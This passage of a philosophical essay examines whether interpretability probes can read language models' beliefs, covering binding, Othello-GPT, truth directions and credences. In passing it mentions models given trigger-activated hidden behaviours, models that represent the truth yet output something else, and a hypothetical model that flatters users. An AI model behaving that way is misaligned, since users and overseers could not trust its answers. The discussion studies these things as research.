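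Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple English sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They calculated the score by dividing the number of propositions that were both true and decoded by the number that were either. If six propositions are true and the probes decode six, five of them correctly, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes came within 10 per cent of the score the researchers got by prompting the model for the information. The probes' success in Spanish suggests that the directions represent countries, jobs and foods, and not just English words, although some of the words are similar in both languages, such as "Italy" and "Italia".

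The researchers also tried to make the model answer wrongly, for example with misleading instructions in the prompt and hidden behaviours activated by a trigger. In these cases, the decoded propositions were more faithful to the passage than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent a passage correctly but then answer incorrectly. If so, the format of a model's output can be a poor guide to the format of its internal representations.

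Chalmers calls the method suggestive but "highly regimented", because the researchers must decide in advance which names, countries and predicates to look for. He proposes combining sparse autoencoders, which can find unexpected concepts, with probes that identify how the model binds them.

### What happens in a longer list

Feng and Steinhardt mostly used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It examined what a model uses to find the answer when asked about one item on the list.

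In one of their examples, the first passage says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the model as it processed the first. What the model says next depends on what that activation contains:

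- If it contains a position, "the second pair", the model should answer "jam".
- If it contains the name in the question, "Ann", the model should answer "ale".
- If it contains a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

Position, the name and the pointer all influenced the models' answers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20, but it explained only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from nearby positions. The effects of the name and the pointer were each concentrated much more sharply on a single item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in one account, which had 95 per cent agreement with the models' probabilities for the next token.

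A model can use both a position signal and a name to answer a single question, and the two carry information differently. The position signal is like a mark on a ruler, where a small slip turns 11 into 12. The name is more like a label, because confusing "Ann" with another name needn't lead to a neighbouring pair. Describing the model's format as only one or the other would therefore be misleading.

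A model also doesn't seem to gather everything it has read into one record. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used passages in which the contents of seven boxes change. Probes couldn't consistently read the state of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token. Perhaps the model stores the information at different words and retrieves what it needs when a question comes. A complete record could still exist somewhere else, but the result is evidence against the model carrying an up-to-date map of the boxes from word to word.

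### Variables in a toy model

Classical symbol processing relies on variables, which can take any value. A computer that runs "b = 8" stores 8 at an address for *b* and can later look it up. Critics of neural networks have long doubted that a network could do this without a built-in mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tested this in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* by training a small network on 450,000 short programs. A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among irrelevant ones. It ends with a query for the value of *z*, and the network has to follow the chain back to 8. The network has 37.8 million parameters, which makes it much smaller than the models behind chatbots, but it has the same basic design.

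The network first learned only that the answer is a digit, which made it right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to pick the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, and reached 56 per cent. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9 per cent.

To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran a program again with the 8 changed to another digit and copied activations from the second run into the first, one place at a time. If copying an activation made the network give the new digit, that activation must have been carrying the number. This worked mostly along the chain, on the right-hand sides of "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". The network had learned to use the activations at each token as memory, so that later parts of the computation could fetch a value from them.

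This is the best evidence here for role-filler independence, because the same mechanism handles different letters and different digits. But the network kept its shortcuts. When a chain started on the first line, an early layer often moved the number straight to the end of the program, skipping the variables in between. In the longest chains, the researchers could trace the number only part of the way. Every line of these programs also has the form "this = that", so the experiment shows that such a network can learn to handle variables, but not that a chatbot uses them when it reads about Alice and Bob.

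Millière and Buckner also review tests in which networks have to recombine what they learned from artificial languages. Standard networks were nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely when the structures were new, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Later work traced some of these failures to superficial features of the tests, and networks did much better once researchers removed those features.

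Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that a network that binds variables is merely a symbol-processing system built from artificial neurons. Millière and Buckner leave open whether this is true. The errors these networks make render the claim less convincing, because a symbol-processing system wouldn't normally confuse two addresses because they are close together, or the eleventh item on a list with the twelfth. If these networks do implement such a system, they only approximate it.

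### Facts in the weights

Binding vectors last only while the model is processing a particular passage. The model's information about the Eiffel Tower's location comes from training, and may have a different format.

The main evidence is still the 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model called GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They found the layer to edit by causal tracing, a method that restores corrupted activations. Chalmers notes that this method identifies what a state represents almost entirely by its effect on the output. That is a weakness, because a layer can be essential to an answer without storing it if the layer only passes on information stored elsewhere.

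The edit changed the model's travel advice, but it didn't work in reverse, from the city to the tower. Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, treating "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately.

In a related problem called the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" may fail on "B is A". For instance, a model that learns from its training text that a composer wrote an opera might be able to name the opera when asked about the composer, but not name the composer when asked about the opera.

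On a map, moving the tower's dot from Paris to Rome also changes what someone finds when she looks at Rome. The one-way failures are therefore evidence against the model storing the tower's location on a single map that it can use from any starting point.

Failures to recall a fact in reverse are weaker evidence against stored sentences. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" mentions both the tower and the city, but a system that stores this sentence still has to find it when needed. A printed phone book contains every subscriber's number but is almost useless for finding a subscriber from a number. On one account of how models recall facts, part of a layer works similarly, responding to a phrase like "The Eiffel Tower is in" by supplying "Paris". People can have the same trouble, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards.

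The difficulty also seems to depend on where the information is. When the facts were in the prompt, the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested could answer both "Who loves pie?" and "What does Ann love?" A model may therefore represent a fact much more flexibly when the fact is in its prompt than when it is only in its weights.

### Does the model use the map?

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that these models represent things in more than one format. Some representations are merely nominal, like the numbers engineers assign to the tokens in a model's vocabulary. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 needn't have anything in common. Other representations are analogue, meaning that the relations between them mirror relations between the things they represent. The activations from which Gurnee and Tegmark read latitudes and longitudes look like an example, since places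 that are close together on the globe have similar values along the directions their probe uses.

This isn't yet what Mallory calls structural representation, which requires the system to use the relations between its vehicles. Suppose a caretaker has a thermometer in each of ten rooms. The heights of the columns mirror the temperatures whether or not anyone compares them. The caretaker uses the relations between the heights if she compares them to find the coldest room, but not if she only ever reads the thermometer in the nursery.

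He explains the difference by distinguishing medium from format. The medium determines how many ways a vehicle can vary, and the format depends on which of these variations the system's operations respond to. The ink on a printed map varies slightly in shade, but if nobody reads anything from the shade, that variation belongs only to the medium. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a similar condition for using a representation. A map of Toronto would not meet it if the owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk.

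The format of a model's representations therefore depends on what the model can do with its vectors. An attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, compares vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, so the similarity between two vectors can affect what the model does. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses all the preceding text into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. Two networks could therefore contain the same map-like arrangement of cities, but only one might be able to use the distances between them.

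According to Mallory, Corey Maley (2026) denies that analogue and structural representation are different kinds of thing. Mallory still thinks they are, but he accepts another of Maley's criticisms. He had required a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents. He now thinks it is enough to have a function *f* from vehicles to contents that preserves the relevant relation:

$$R(x_1,x_2) \leftrightarrow R'(f(x_1),f(x_2))$$

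*R* is a relation between two vehicles, such as one lying further along a certain direction than the other, and *R′* is a relation between what they represent, such as one town being further north. On this definition, two vehicles can have the same content, which the old definition ruled out for no good reason. For example, a model might have one vector for "Florence" and another for "Firenze", both representing the same city in the same place.

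Mallory's distinction suggests what to test, whether or not there are two kinds of representation here. A probe that recovers coordinates shows that the medium mirrors the globe. To show that this mirroring is part of the format, researchers could shift a town's activation northwards and check whether the model's answers about its distance from other towns change to match. There is already some evidence of this kind for the position signal in long lists. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied in a different position signal, the model's answers moved to that part of the list, and its errors clustered around the new position. Mallory mentions that analogue formats limit the damage from noise in this way, because a small error in the vehicle produces only a small error in the content.

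### Comparison with a language of thought

The table below compares these findings with the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues associate with a language of thought. The toy model is the network that Wu and colleagues trained on programs, and the released models include commercial chatbots and models that anyone can download.

| Property | Toy model | Released language models |
|---|---|---|
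| Discrete constituents | Yes: researchers can change the number a variable holds | Largely: researchers can exchange markers and leave the countries alone, but the markers vary continuously (Feng and Steinhardt) |
| Role-filler independence | Yes: one mechanism for different letters and digits | Partly: markers carry over to other subjects, but they show which pair, not which role (Feng and Steinhardt) |
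| Predicate–argument structure | Hardly tested: every line uses "=" | Not shown: the researchers supply "LivesIn" (Feng and colleagues) |
| Logical operators | Not tested | Not tested in these experiments |
| Inferential promiscuity | Limited: follows chains, but answers only one kind of question | Mixed: the edited fact affected travel advice but not the reverse question (Chalmers) |
| Abstract content | Not tested | Mixed: one unit for text and pictures of a bridge, but separate treatment of "Cheese" and "Fromage" (Chalmers) |

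The evidence is strongest for the first two properties and weakest for predicates and logical operators, partly because the experiments barely tested for the latter two. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim that the properties tend to occur together, but they base this on research into human and animal minds. A network trained on text might have a different mixture, so it would be risky to assume that a model with some of the properties has the rest.

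Researchers could extend Feng and Steinhardt's method to logical operators such as negation. They could give a model the passages "Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg doesn't live in Italy", look for a consistent difference in the activations, and test whether adding it to the activations for other passages reverses the model's answers about jobs and foods as well as countries. A separate, reusable vector for "not" would be much more like a word than like anything on a map. If each negated sentence changed the activations differently, the model might still answer every question correctly, but it wouldn't be using a symbol for negation.

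## Can interpretability tell one content from a similar one?

If researchers ran this experiment and found a reusable vector for "not", they would still need to know what the model was negating. A state that seems to mean "Greg lives in Italy" might instead mean "The passage says that Greg lives in Italy", or "'Italy' is the right answer to a question about Greg". These contents are usually true together, so researchers would need cases in which one is true and another is false to tell them apart.

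### Information and use

The two usual tests of what a state represents come from Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In Yetman's summary, a pattern of activations passes the information test if it carries information about some property, and the use test if the system uses that information to do its task. Harding adds that the state must be able to misrepresent the property, which raises separate questions about function and error.

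A probe can show that a model's activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and an edit can show whether the model uses that information to choose the verb form. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular, which should turn "are" into "is".

These tests can rule out some rival contents. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet are", a state that tracked only the noun nearest the verb would represent a singular noun, although the subject is plural. But a state that meant "The next verb should be plural" could pass both tests, because it would carry the same information and editing it would also change the verb.

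To separate the two contents, one needs an output other than the verb that depends on the number of keys. After "The keys to the cabinet could be anywhere, and I need to find", the model should write "them". The verb "could" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so it doesn't indicate the number. If editing the state at "keys" changes the pronoun to "it", the state is probably about the keys rather than the next verb.

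### Mine or black?

Researchers faced a similar choice with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc changes the colour of any line of opposing discs it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves. It learned to continue games legally, and probes could recover the board position from its activations.

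Those probes labelled each square black, white or empty. They had to be non-linear, meaning that they could do more than multiply activations by fixed coefficients and add up the results. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then tried other labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The best accuracy in any layer was:

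| Labels | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | – |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gave 61.8 per cent.

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if the disc on e4 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If *c* is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

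$$c = m \times t$$

If the model encodes *m* and *t* along separate directions, a linear probe can only compute a score of the form *am* + *bt* + *k*. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are both 1 or both −1, and white when one is 1 and the other is −1. The average score is *k* for the two black cases and also for the two white cases, so no choice of *a* and *b* can give black discs consistently higher scores than white ones. A non-linear probe can distinguish them by computing the product *mt*, which is 1 for black discs and −1 for white ones.

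The information test therefore supports both answers, because the activations carry information about colour and about ownership, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one from the other. The reason to favour "mine" is that the model could extract it more easily. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Nanda and colleagues speculated that models often use linear encodings because matrix multiplication, a basic operation in each layer, can easily extract different combinations of linear features for each neuron.

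For the use test, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and pushed the activations for one square in each towards "mine" or "yours". They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, the model averaged 2.72 errors per board without the push and 0.10 with it.

This alone doesn't show that the state means "mine". On black's turn, changing e4 from "yours" to "mine" gives a board on which e4 is black, so a model that represented colours should respond in the same way. On white's turn, the same change should make e4 white if the state means "mine". Nanda and colleagues used the same directions for both players' turns, so their result is evidence that the model represents ownership rather than colour.

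Even "mine" may be slightly misleading, because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players and isn't on either side. "Belongs to whoever moves next" seems more accurate. Friedman and Duede treat the Othello results as a warning that researchers may find their own concepts instead of the ones the model uses.

### A board that the model doesn't consult

A smaller Othello model shows why the use test is necessary. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a single-layer model that plays legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe can read the board from its activations, but changing the encoded board doesn't change its moves in the expected way. A four-layer model does use the encoded board, but probes alone would barely distinguish the two models.

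The full Othello-GPT also uses its board representation, but apparently not for everything. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model takes shortcuts near the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The model still uses the board at that stage, since interventions on 1,000 late positions left only 0.11 errors on average.

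Later work found that Othello-GPT relies on many local heuristics, rules that each apply to only some squares and positions. For example, a rule might mark g1 as a legal move whenever f1 is "yours" and e1 is "mine". No part of the model would then need to use the state of the whole board.

This makes the content of each state harder to settle. If the state for f1 affected only captures along that row, it might mean "f1 is open to capture from the side" rather than "f1 is yours". The case that the state is about who owns f1 gets stronger as more rules, and more varied ones, use it.

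### When no linear probe can decide

Sometimes two contents match so closely that a whole class of probes can't separate them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) examined this problem using sequences from hidden Markov models, which pass through hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. Someone who watches the symbols can estimate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities together are called a belief state. The paper tested whether language models track the belief state or only the next symbol.

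Imagine a machine that tosses one of two coins behind a screen. Coin A lands heads 90 per cent of the time and coin B 20 per cent. If *b* is the probability that the machine is using coin A, the probability of heads is

$$0.9b + 0.2(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.7b$$

If a linear probe reads the probability of heads, subtracting 0.2 from its output and dividing the result by 0.7 gives a probe that reads *b*. The second probe will be just as accurate, so neither probe's success can show which of the two quantities the model represents.

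Suppose there are three coins, which land heads 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. An observer who is sure the machine is using the 50 per cent coin expects heads with probability 0.5, and so does one who thinks the other two coins are equally likely. These observers have different belief states but make the same prediction, so a probe for belief states could find information that the prediction of the next flip doesn't contain.

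The experiment compared 40 such processes. Where theory implied that a belief state contained more information than the next prediction, probes found correspondingly more in the activations. In a process called Mess3, where the belief state and the next prediction are linear functions of each other, probes found nothing extra. This design is better than reporting one high score because it tests a prediction about how much the rival content should explain.

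The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a model's states are about words or about the world. If "Paris is the likely next word" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" occur together in every prompt used, researchers need different prompts rather than a better probe to tell them apart.

### Reading truth from activations

Truth is the property of most interest for belief. Researchers feed a model true and false statements, record its activations, and train a probe on those activations to tell the true statements from the false ones. Such a probe might reveal what the model takes to be true even when it outputs something else.

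In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this kind, with impressive accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the data included claims such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even for probes that had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes were therefore not detecting truth in general.

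An account by Bürger and colleagues may explain the failure. As Friedman and Duede describe it, models track truth along two directions. One works for statements in general, and the other is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In a simplified version, each statement gets two numbers:

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 |
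| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 |

The two numbers agree for affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can't learn which one to use. If it uses only the polarity-sensitive number, it gets every negated statement wrong. If it adds the two, every negated statement scores zero, and the probe can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

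*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classifier based on this account identified true statements with 94 per cent accuracy from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B. The information was easiest to read in the early to middle layers. The model may therefore give a wrong answer even when it has worked out the right one.

Friedman and Duede think that a second, rarely used truth direction would make a model's mental life very different from ours. But the second direction may have an ordinary use. In the simplified table, it gives the truth of the statement without "not". A model would need this information if it evaluated "Paris is the capital of France" first and then reversed the result for the negated statement. The direction could also indicate only that "Paris" and "capital of France" go together, which would produce the same numbers in the table.

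*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) argues that a model represents false statements, like "Penguins can fly", differently from impossible ones, like "The circle has four corners". The experiment never trained a probe on one version of a statement and tested it on another. Classifiers that used only length or wording did little better than chance. One probe reached 92 per cent balanced accuracy, which gives both categories equal weight, but only 12 of the model's 85 answers were in the smaller category, so a few different answers could have changed the score considerably.

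### Four requirements for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a representation of truth to count as a belief. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs. It may still be wrong about difficult or disputed ones.
- **Coherence:** the states should be roughly consistent, and the same method should work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
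- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding should work in different domains, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief.

An imagined experiment illustrates what it means for a model to use a representation as a belief. A model reads that it is raining and, given a choice between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple, chooses the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now chooses the newspaper, this is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

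Real cases are harder to judge, because what someone does with a belief depends on her other mental states. Accurate beliefs help both people who want to tell the truth and people who want to deceive, but the two groups say different things. Researchers therefore need some idea of a model's goals to know how a change in its beliefs should affect its behavior.

Uniformity is the most debatable requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because a single method of decoding makes beliefs easier to find. They accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. A model's failure to meet this requirement might therefore reflect our methods more than the model itself.

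Mendozza and Søgaard tested the four requirements with linear probes on activations from single attention heads and from the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer adds to. In large models, the probes were strongly sensitive to truth, which supports accuracy. Steering the models by pushing their activations changed their behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes, whose confidence matches how often they are right, and by testing probes on data sets they had not been trained on.

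Training on diverse data produced uniform truth directions, meaning that they were consistent across domains, with particularly encouraging results for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly requires only that a state play a few central roles of belief.

This goes well beyond a high score on one set of facts, and it answers some of the doubts that the negation test raised. But the uniformity result depends on the training data. A probe trained on several domains has to find a direction that works for all of them, but the model itself may not use one direction for all of them. A more basic question is whether another content could meet the same requirements.

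### True or widely believed?

Suppose a researcher tests a truth probe on 1,000 statements, divided as follows:

| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---:|---:|
| True | 480 | 30 |
| False | 20 | 470 |

Truth and popularity agree on 480 + 470 = 950 statements. A probe that tracked only whether people widely believe a statement would therefore score 95 per cent as a truth probe. A probe that tracked truth but erred at random 5 per cent of the time would have the same expected score.

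The remaining 50 statements separate them. These statements might include "Bananas are berries", which is true in botany but surprises many people, and "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", which is false but popular. On these 50, the popularity probe scores zero and the truth probe should get 47 or 48 right.

Researchers tend to leave out statements where the truth differs from what most people believe. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that researchers need clear, settled facts to train and test their probes, and these are also facts that most people accept and anyone can look up. This selection helps make truth coincide with popularity in the data. Adding negations doesn't change this, since people who believe that Paris is the capital of France also reject the claim that it isn't.

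A popularity probe could also do fairly well on the four requirements. It would be accurate and work for both geography and biology, and using it to steer the model might change what the model says. It should do worse on coherence, because a claim and its negation can both be unpopular. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, but neither view is widely believed. The moderate coherence that Mendozza and Søgaard report might come from imperfect beliefs or from a property that only resembles truth.

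Requiring coherence isn't enough by itself either. "Was true in 1950" meets every logical condition that "is true" meets. Exactly one of "The Soviet Union exists" and its negation was true in 1950, and a conjunction was true then if both its parts were. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that looked for truth mainly by checking for consistency. Levinstein and Herrmann found it fragile, and they think this is because too many properties are consistent in this way.

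In the test with 50 statements, a probe that reads the model's beliefs correctly will reproduce any popular mistake the model shares.

Invented facts avoid this. A researcher could tell a model that most people on an island believe the old well is dry, but that it is full. In other versions, the islanders are right, or they think the well is full when it is dry. This makes truth and popularity independent, and the researcher controls what the model has read about each. She can then push the activations along the supposed truth direction and ask the model whether the well is dry and what the islanders think. If the direction represents truth, only the answer about the well should change.

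This deals with only one rival to truth. Friedman and Duede also mention being reasonable and being widely believed by experts, and each would need statements that separate it from truth. Testing many rivals on the same few statements wouldn't work, because two rivals might match on every statement.

### Belief or acceptance?

A probe might identify what a state represents without showing whether the state is a belief. Suppose a model reads that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that two mechanisms produce these answers. One acts like a slot that holds the colour, and the other like a router that selects Anna's view or reality.

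When Steele and colleagues swapped the slot's activations between the two kinds of question, the answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the other colour in the three models they tested. The slot seems to hold "blue" without recording whether blue is the real colour or only what Anna thinks. A probe on the slot would not detect this difference. The router is part of the model's account of Anna, not of its own attitudes, but a model might also separate its own beliefs from its suppositions in a similar way.

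Friedman and Duede are particularly concerned with acceptance, a notion they take from Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, and stop accepting it when she goes home. Her acceptance guides what she does, stays fairly consistent and can be about any subject, so it could meet much the same requirements as a belief.

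Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same in different contexts, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think that existing probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. They recommend studying behaviour in many different settings.

But behaviour alone can also mislead. Suppose a host has a credence of 0.95 that a cake contains no nuts. She serves it to most of her guests but not to one with a severe allergy. Her choice changes with the stakes while her belief stays the same. Researchers could test a model for this pattern by changing the stakes without changing the evidence and checking whether a probe's reading changed along with the model's choice. They could then change the evidence and keep the stakes fixed. A reading that changed only with the evidence would be evidence of belief.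 Friedman and Duede's criticism of existing probes is fair, but it seems more a reason to combine probing with their behavioural approach than to give up probing.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models usually failed to retract a wrong answer when probes indicated that they "believed" it. Steering the activations away from belief made the models more likely to check the answer and take it back. The probed state has an effect that we would expect from belief. But it might also be a kind of commitment to the answer just given, which a model could have without taking the answer to be true.

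Researchers using a probe could even mistake a model's desires for beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that if a model wanted certain statements to be true, and its desires happened to correlate with the facts, a probe could use those desires to predict which statements were true.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) offers a different way to tell belief from other attitudes. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a chef. The paper argues that a model trained only to predict text may have no states with this standard, but that further training that rewards truthfulness could supply it. If so, a probe of the present activations alone couldn't identify a belief, because whether a state is a belief would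 depend partly on how the model was trained.

### From tokens to credences

An entry in a thought log may also state a degree of belief, or credence. A language model's credences can't be read straight from the probabilities it computes, because those are for tokens and a credence is confidence in a proposition. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "France" 0.2 and "the" 0.1. The model needn't doubt that the tower is in Paris, since "France" and "the heart of Paris" are also good ways to continue.

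Keeling and Street describe three ways in which researchers try to measure credences. To find out how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they can:

- ask it to state its confidence, for instance as a percentage;
- ask who directed the film 100 times and count how often it says Fincher; or
- ask whether he did, true or false, and look up the probability of the token "True".

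A stated percentage is partly a matter of chance, because the model draws its words from a probability distribution and might have given a different number. Repeating the question reduces this problem, but the results depend on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature, *T*, which appears in the formula that turns the model's score for each token, *x*, into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

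Suppose that "True" has a score of 1.1, "False" has a score of 0, and the other tokens are too unlikely to matter. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "True" is 75 per cent. At 0.5 it is 90 per cent, and at 2 it is 63 per cent. It would be strange if adjusting the temperature changed how confident the model was about who directed the film.

The method for drawing tokens also matters. If the program always picks the most probable token, the model will output "True" every time the question is repeated and will appear completely confident.

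Keeling and Street think one can avoid these distortions by sampling from the whole distribution at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. But this only makes the answer frequencies match the token probabilities the model learned, and they see no established reason why those frequencies should reveal a credence. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but also quite possible that most of the credences scientists attribute to them are wrong.

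Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic. Their account uses the Minimal Assent Connection to assign strength of belief directly from next-token probabilities. Using assent avoids the problem with "France" and "the", because the researcher puts the whole proposition to the model and looks only at whether the model agrees.

Assent can differ from belief, though. A model that has learned to flatter users might give "True" a probability of 0.9 after a user states a theory she favors, and 0.2 after another user attacks the same theory. Both numbers accurately measure how likely the model is to agree, but if it has a credence in the theory at all, at least one of them is a poor measure of that credence.

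*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* addresses this by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer may reflect poorly. Its method infers that quantity from answers to several prompts and estimates how well each prompt measures it. In tests that included the party game Werewolf and screening for kidney disease, beliefs inferred this way helped to predict what capable models did. The method should work well when the errors in different prompts are unrelated, but if every prompt invites flattery, it may instead infer what the model thinks the user wants to hear.

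### Two names for one person

Truth probes are also limited because they read only a verdict from the activations. The researcher gets the rest of the content from the sentence she fed in. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Paris is in France" should get the same verdict, even though their contents differ. Similarly, a propositional probe that outputs "LivesIn" gets that predicate from its designers.

If two sentences get different verdicts, the model's states must differ somehow, but if they get the same verdict, their contents may be the same or different. This matters in the case of the Babylonian astronomer who accepts "Hesperus shines in the evening" and rejects "Phosphorus shines in the evening", although both names refer to Venus.

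Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement, sentences with the same content should get the same verdict. On the Russellian view, the two sentences about Venus express one proposition, so different verdicts would count against a model's coherence. But if the sentences have different contents, as they do on Frege's view, different verdicts might reveal exactly what the model believes. Researchers therefore have to decide how finely to distinguish contents before they can score the test.

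Levinstein and Herrmann's work on negation shows that verdicts can depend on how researchers phrase a statement. Testing names for the same thing calls for a different design. Famous pairs such as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are a poor choice, because most models will have read that both are Venus. Invented people would be better. One version of a passage might say:

The novelist J. Thorne lives in Oslo. Marta Lind teaches chemistry. "J. Thorne" is Marta Lind's pen name.

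A second version replaces the last sentence with "J. Thorne's books sell well." The test could then go like this:

1. Ask where Marta Lind lives. The model should say Oslo after the first version, and that it doesn't know after the second.
2. Edit the activations for J. Thorne so that the model places the novelist in Bergen, and ask about Marta Lind again.
3. Repeat the edit with an unrelated person, to check that it doesn't simply make the model say "Bergen".

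Suppose the edit changes the answer about Marta Lind after the first version but not after the second. The model would then be treating the names as one person's only when it had been told so.

Researchers could then test how the model does so by blocking its access to its activations for the sentence about the pen name after it has read the first version. If an edit to J. Thorne's city still changed the answer about Marta Lind, the model would probably have combined its information about them in one place. If the edit no longer changed the answer, the model might be storing two records and using the sentence to connect them.

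The second version matters most for belief reports. Before any edit, the model would output "J. Thorne lives in Oslo" but not "Marta Lind lives in Oslo." A Fregean could say that the model believes one proposition and not the other. A naive Russellian would say that it believes a single proposition in one way and not in another, and would expect the same results as the Fregean at every step. So the test could show that the model has separate states for the two names, but not whether those states differ in content.

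## Can an attribution be true or false when several contents fit?

After the test with J. Thorne and Marta Lind, a Fregean and a naive Russellian could still disagree about what the model believes. Perhaps one of them is right and nobody has yet found a way to tell which, or perhaps nothing about the model makes either of them right.

The content of a state is indeterminate if all the facts together leave several contents equally correct for it. This is easy to confuse with the content being unknown. Nobody knows whether Galileo had a mole on his left shoulder, but either he had one or he didn't. The question of whether Hamlet had one has no answer, because Shakespeare doesn't say and there is nowhere else to look.

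A fact can also be determinate even if no one can ever discover it. Chalmers points out that a system's attitudes might sometimes depend on whether a program ever stops running, which no algorithm can work out for every program. A thought log would then have a correct entry that the interpreter might never be able to identify.

### Rabbits and antipodes

The classic argument for indeterminacy comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist translating a language unrelated to her own. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of one.

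A linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", since an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist first has to translate the word she takes to mean "same". If it means "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker would say yes on either translation. Quine thought that she could always make adjustments like this one. In his view, even a complete record of what people would say in every situation would fit both translations, and no further fact would make one of them right.

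Davidson applied the argument to belief. Suppose a man watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its second mast further back. An interpreter can conclude that he misjudged where the mast is and has a false belief, or that he uses "yawl" for the boats other people call ketches and has a true belief. She can ask him more questions, but she has to interpret his answers too.

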